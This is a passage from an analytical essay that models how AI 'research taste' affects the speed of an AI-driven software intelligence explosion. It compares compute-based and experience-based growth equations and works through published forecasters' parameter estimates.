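Projected acceleration also depends on how much taste varies among human researchers. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* guesses, without data, that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile. Lifland's December curve implies a factor of only 2.2. If "the very best" means one researcher in a thousand, the tenfold guess would lower b to 0.67, slightly more aggressive than AI 2027. If it means one in a million, b would be 0.88.

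There is also a structural assumption in the way taste enters the equation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard growth equation in which research effort has an exponent, λ:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−β) × (research effort)^λ

The AI Futures Model applies diminishing returns to coders and chips when calculating experiment throughput, but it then multiplies throughput by taste with an exponent of 1. If taste instead had a smaller exponent, λ, a taste-only singularity would require λ × m to exceed β. Kokotajlo's estimates would meet this condition only if λ were above 0.84, and Halstead's only if it were above 0.88.

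λ could be much lower than that if better taste worked like extra labour. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute about two thirds of the weight in research cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1. With taste counted as part of labour, λ would be about a third. Lifland's December b would rise to 7, and even Kokotajlo's August b would be about 3.

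The argument for an exponent of 1 is that researchers with better taste get more value from the same chips, so limited compute doesn't reduce the gain. But the improvements found in two good experiments can overlap. If two training methods each save 10% of the compute but save only 15% together, doubling the value of each experiment won't quite double progress.

### The experience-based rule with the loop closed

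Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the values of its parameters. The rule for taste is a dispute of this kind. The earlier examples of the stock equation set the speed of the frontier by hand, but in a takeoff the company's own research moves it. Better taste speeds up progress, and faster progress makes taste go out of date sooner. Two equations therefore have to hold at once:

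T = sX / (kg)

g = S^(−β) × T × X

The first gives the steady state of taste, where s is the taste gained per experiment and k is the share lost per unit of frontier movement. The second is the AI Futures Model's rule for software progress, in units that remove the constant. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

g² = (s/k) × X² × S^(−β)

Suppose that AIs learn more from each experiment as software improves, so that s grows as S^q. Taking the square root shows how the pace and taste change:

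g ∝ X × S^((q − β)/2)

T ∝ S^((q + β)/2)

Progress accelerates only if q is greater than β. This condition has the same form as under the compute-based rule, but here q describes how fast AIs improve at learning from experiments. The condition doesn't depend on how good AIs already are at choosing experiments.

If the AIs never get better at learning (q = 0), taste still rises as S^(β/2). As ideas become harder to find, the company runs more experiments for each doubling of software efficiency, so its AIs learn more before the field moves on. The resulting improvement in taste offsets half of the added difficulty on a logarithmic scale.

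The next table compares the rules for a company with a fixed experiment throughput. All rows use a β of 0.315. The pace is relative to its starting value, and the last column again assumes that software efficiency starts out doubling once a month.

| Assumption about taste | Pace after a 10-fold rise in S | Pace after a 1,000-fold rise in S | Months for the 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste stays fixed | 0.48 | 0.11 | 36 |
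| Compute-based, m = 0.248 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 13 |
| Experience-based, q = 0 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 18 |
| Experience-based, q = 0.124 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 14 |
| Experience-based, q = 0.248 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 11 |

Projected acceleration depends most on whether taste improves at all. The choice between the two rules matters less, and the experience-based rule can give the faster takeoff. When q equals Lifland's December value for m, progress slows by 7% over a tenfold rise in software efficiency under the experience-based rule, compared with 14% under the compute-based rule.

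The order reverses when progress accelerates. With an exponent of 0.375, Kokotajlo's August value, a tenfold rise in software efficiency speeds up progress by 15% under the compute-based rule but by only 7% under the experience-based rule. A moving frontier holds progress back more as the company speeds up and less as it slows down.

The rate of loss, k, affects the speed of research but not whether it accelerates. Halving k would make research 1.4 times as fast at every level of software efficiency and leave both exponents unchanged. But if k fell as software improved, the effect would be the same as that of a higher q. Forecasters therefore need to know how the rates of learning and generalisation change with capability more than they need either rate for a single model.

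### How much of the taste slope would carry over

Nobody has measured q, and setting it equal to m gives a high estimate, because the taste slope also reflects newer models' extra experience. If that experience accounts for half of the slope, only the other half reflects how capability raises sample efficiency. Lifland's December figure would then give a q of 0.124, the value in the fourth row of the table.

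The same correction would eliminate the acceleration in the other two forecasts. Half of Kokotajlo's m is 0.188 and half of Halstead's is 0.179, both far below a β of 0.315. Under this version of the experience-based rule, Kokotajlo's estimates imply acceleration only if at least 84% of the slope comes from capability, and Halstead's only if at least 88% does. Neither forecaster has published such a breakdown.

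These shares assume that a researcher's existing taste doesn't affect how much the next experiment teaches. If good judgement leads to more informative experiments, acceleration becomes easier. Suppose that sample efficiency grows as T^p × S^q, where p lies between 0 and 1. The condition for acceleration becomes:

q > (1 − p) × β

At p = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition. At p = 0.5, q only has to exceed 0.158, so Lifland's full December slope would be steep enough, but half of it would not. At p = 1, where doubling taste doubles the learning from each experiment, any improvement in learning that comes from capability would be enough. Evidence that AIs learn mainly from experience would therefore not rule out a taste-only singularity.

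If returns to experience diminish, so that the ten-thousandth experiment teaches less than the first, the number of experiments matters less and the results move towards those of the compute-based rule with m equal to q. When p is zero, the threshold stays at β. A company below that threshold would slow down more sharply than the linear equation predicts, because extra experiments would improve its taste less.

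### Taste that fades with time

This assumes that taste goes out of date only when the company moves the frontier. In the earlier example, an AI system with a taste of 2 observes 1,000 experiments a year while software efficiency doubles twice a year. If throughput doubles, the pace immediately rises to four doublings a year. The system then gains 2 units of taste a year from 2,000 experiments and loses 0.25 × 4 × 2 = 2 units, so its taste stays the same while progress is twice as fast.

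If taste faded by half every year regardless of progress, the system would gain 2 units and lose only 1 at first. Its taste would rise until it reached 4. With twice the experiments and twice the taste, the pace would be four times what it was, ignoring the extra difficulty as software improves. The general formula is:

g ∝ s × X² × S^(−β)

If taste fades with time, doubling research throughput quadruples the pace of progress, and halving it cuts the pace to a quarter. Once coding labour is abundant, a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces throughput 4.5-fold. Progress would then be 4.5 times slower if taste depended on the frontier, but about 20 times slower if taste faded with time. The AI Futures Project wants to use its model to predict the effects of policies that limit compute, and those predictions could depend heavily on which assumption the model uses.

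Calendar time probably fits a small company in a large field better, because its rivals move the frontier whatever it does. It also fits human teams whose members forget things or leave. For a leading company whose AIs keep complete records, most of the loss would come from its own progress, so the frontier version seems more realistic. But if rivals publish their experiments, even the leader can learn from the results without using its own chips.

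With throughput fixed, the calendar version gives a pace proportional to S^(q − β). This is the compute-based rule with q in place of m, even though taste here comes entirely from experience. A forecaster who saw only the resulting curve of software progress couldn't tell which rule produced it.

### What the simple equations leave out

The equations above assume that taste has already adjusted to the current pace. That is reasonable after several doublings of software efficiency, but not when AIs first take over research. An AI trained on a company's full archive could start well above the steady state, and one trained only on published papers could start below it.

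The equations also make sample efficiency depend only on software. If larger training runs produce models that learn more from each experiment, new chips would increase both the number of experiments and how much models learn from each one. The equations also leave out the training delay that the August revision added.

Throughput might not stay fixed either, because AI researchers could find ways to run more experiments on the same chips. But neither rule accounts for Trammell's point that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which would slow progress.

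The forecasters use judgement to correct for some of these gaps, and the corrections can be large. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to ASI in under three years. He raised it to 60%, mainly because AIs might also automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy, which the model doesn't include. His adjusted median for the time from the Automated Coder to ASI was two years, compared with about five in the simulations. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year only from 26% to 30%.

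Halstead makes a similar adjustment in his August forecast. He caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. A slow rise in taste therefore affects the published forecasts less than the raw simulations, because the forecasters expect new chips and a more automated economy to shorten the slowest takeoffs. Both take time to build, so they would do little to speed up a takeoff that lasts only months, and the rule for taste keeps most of its influence on takeoffs that short.
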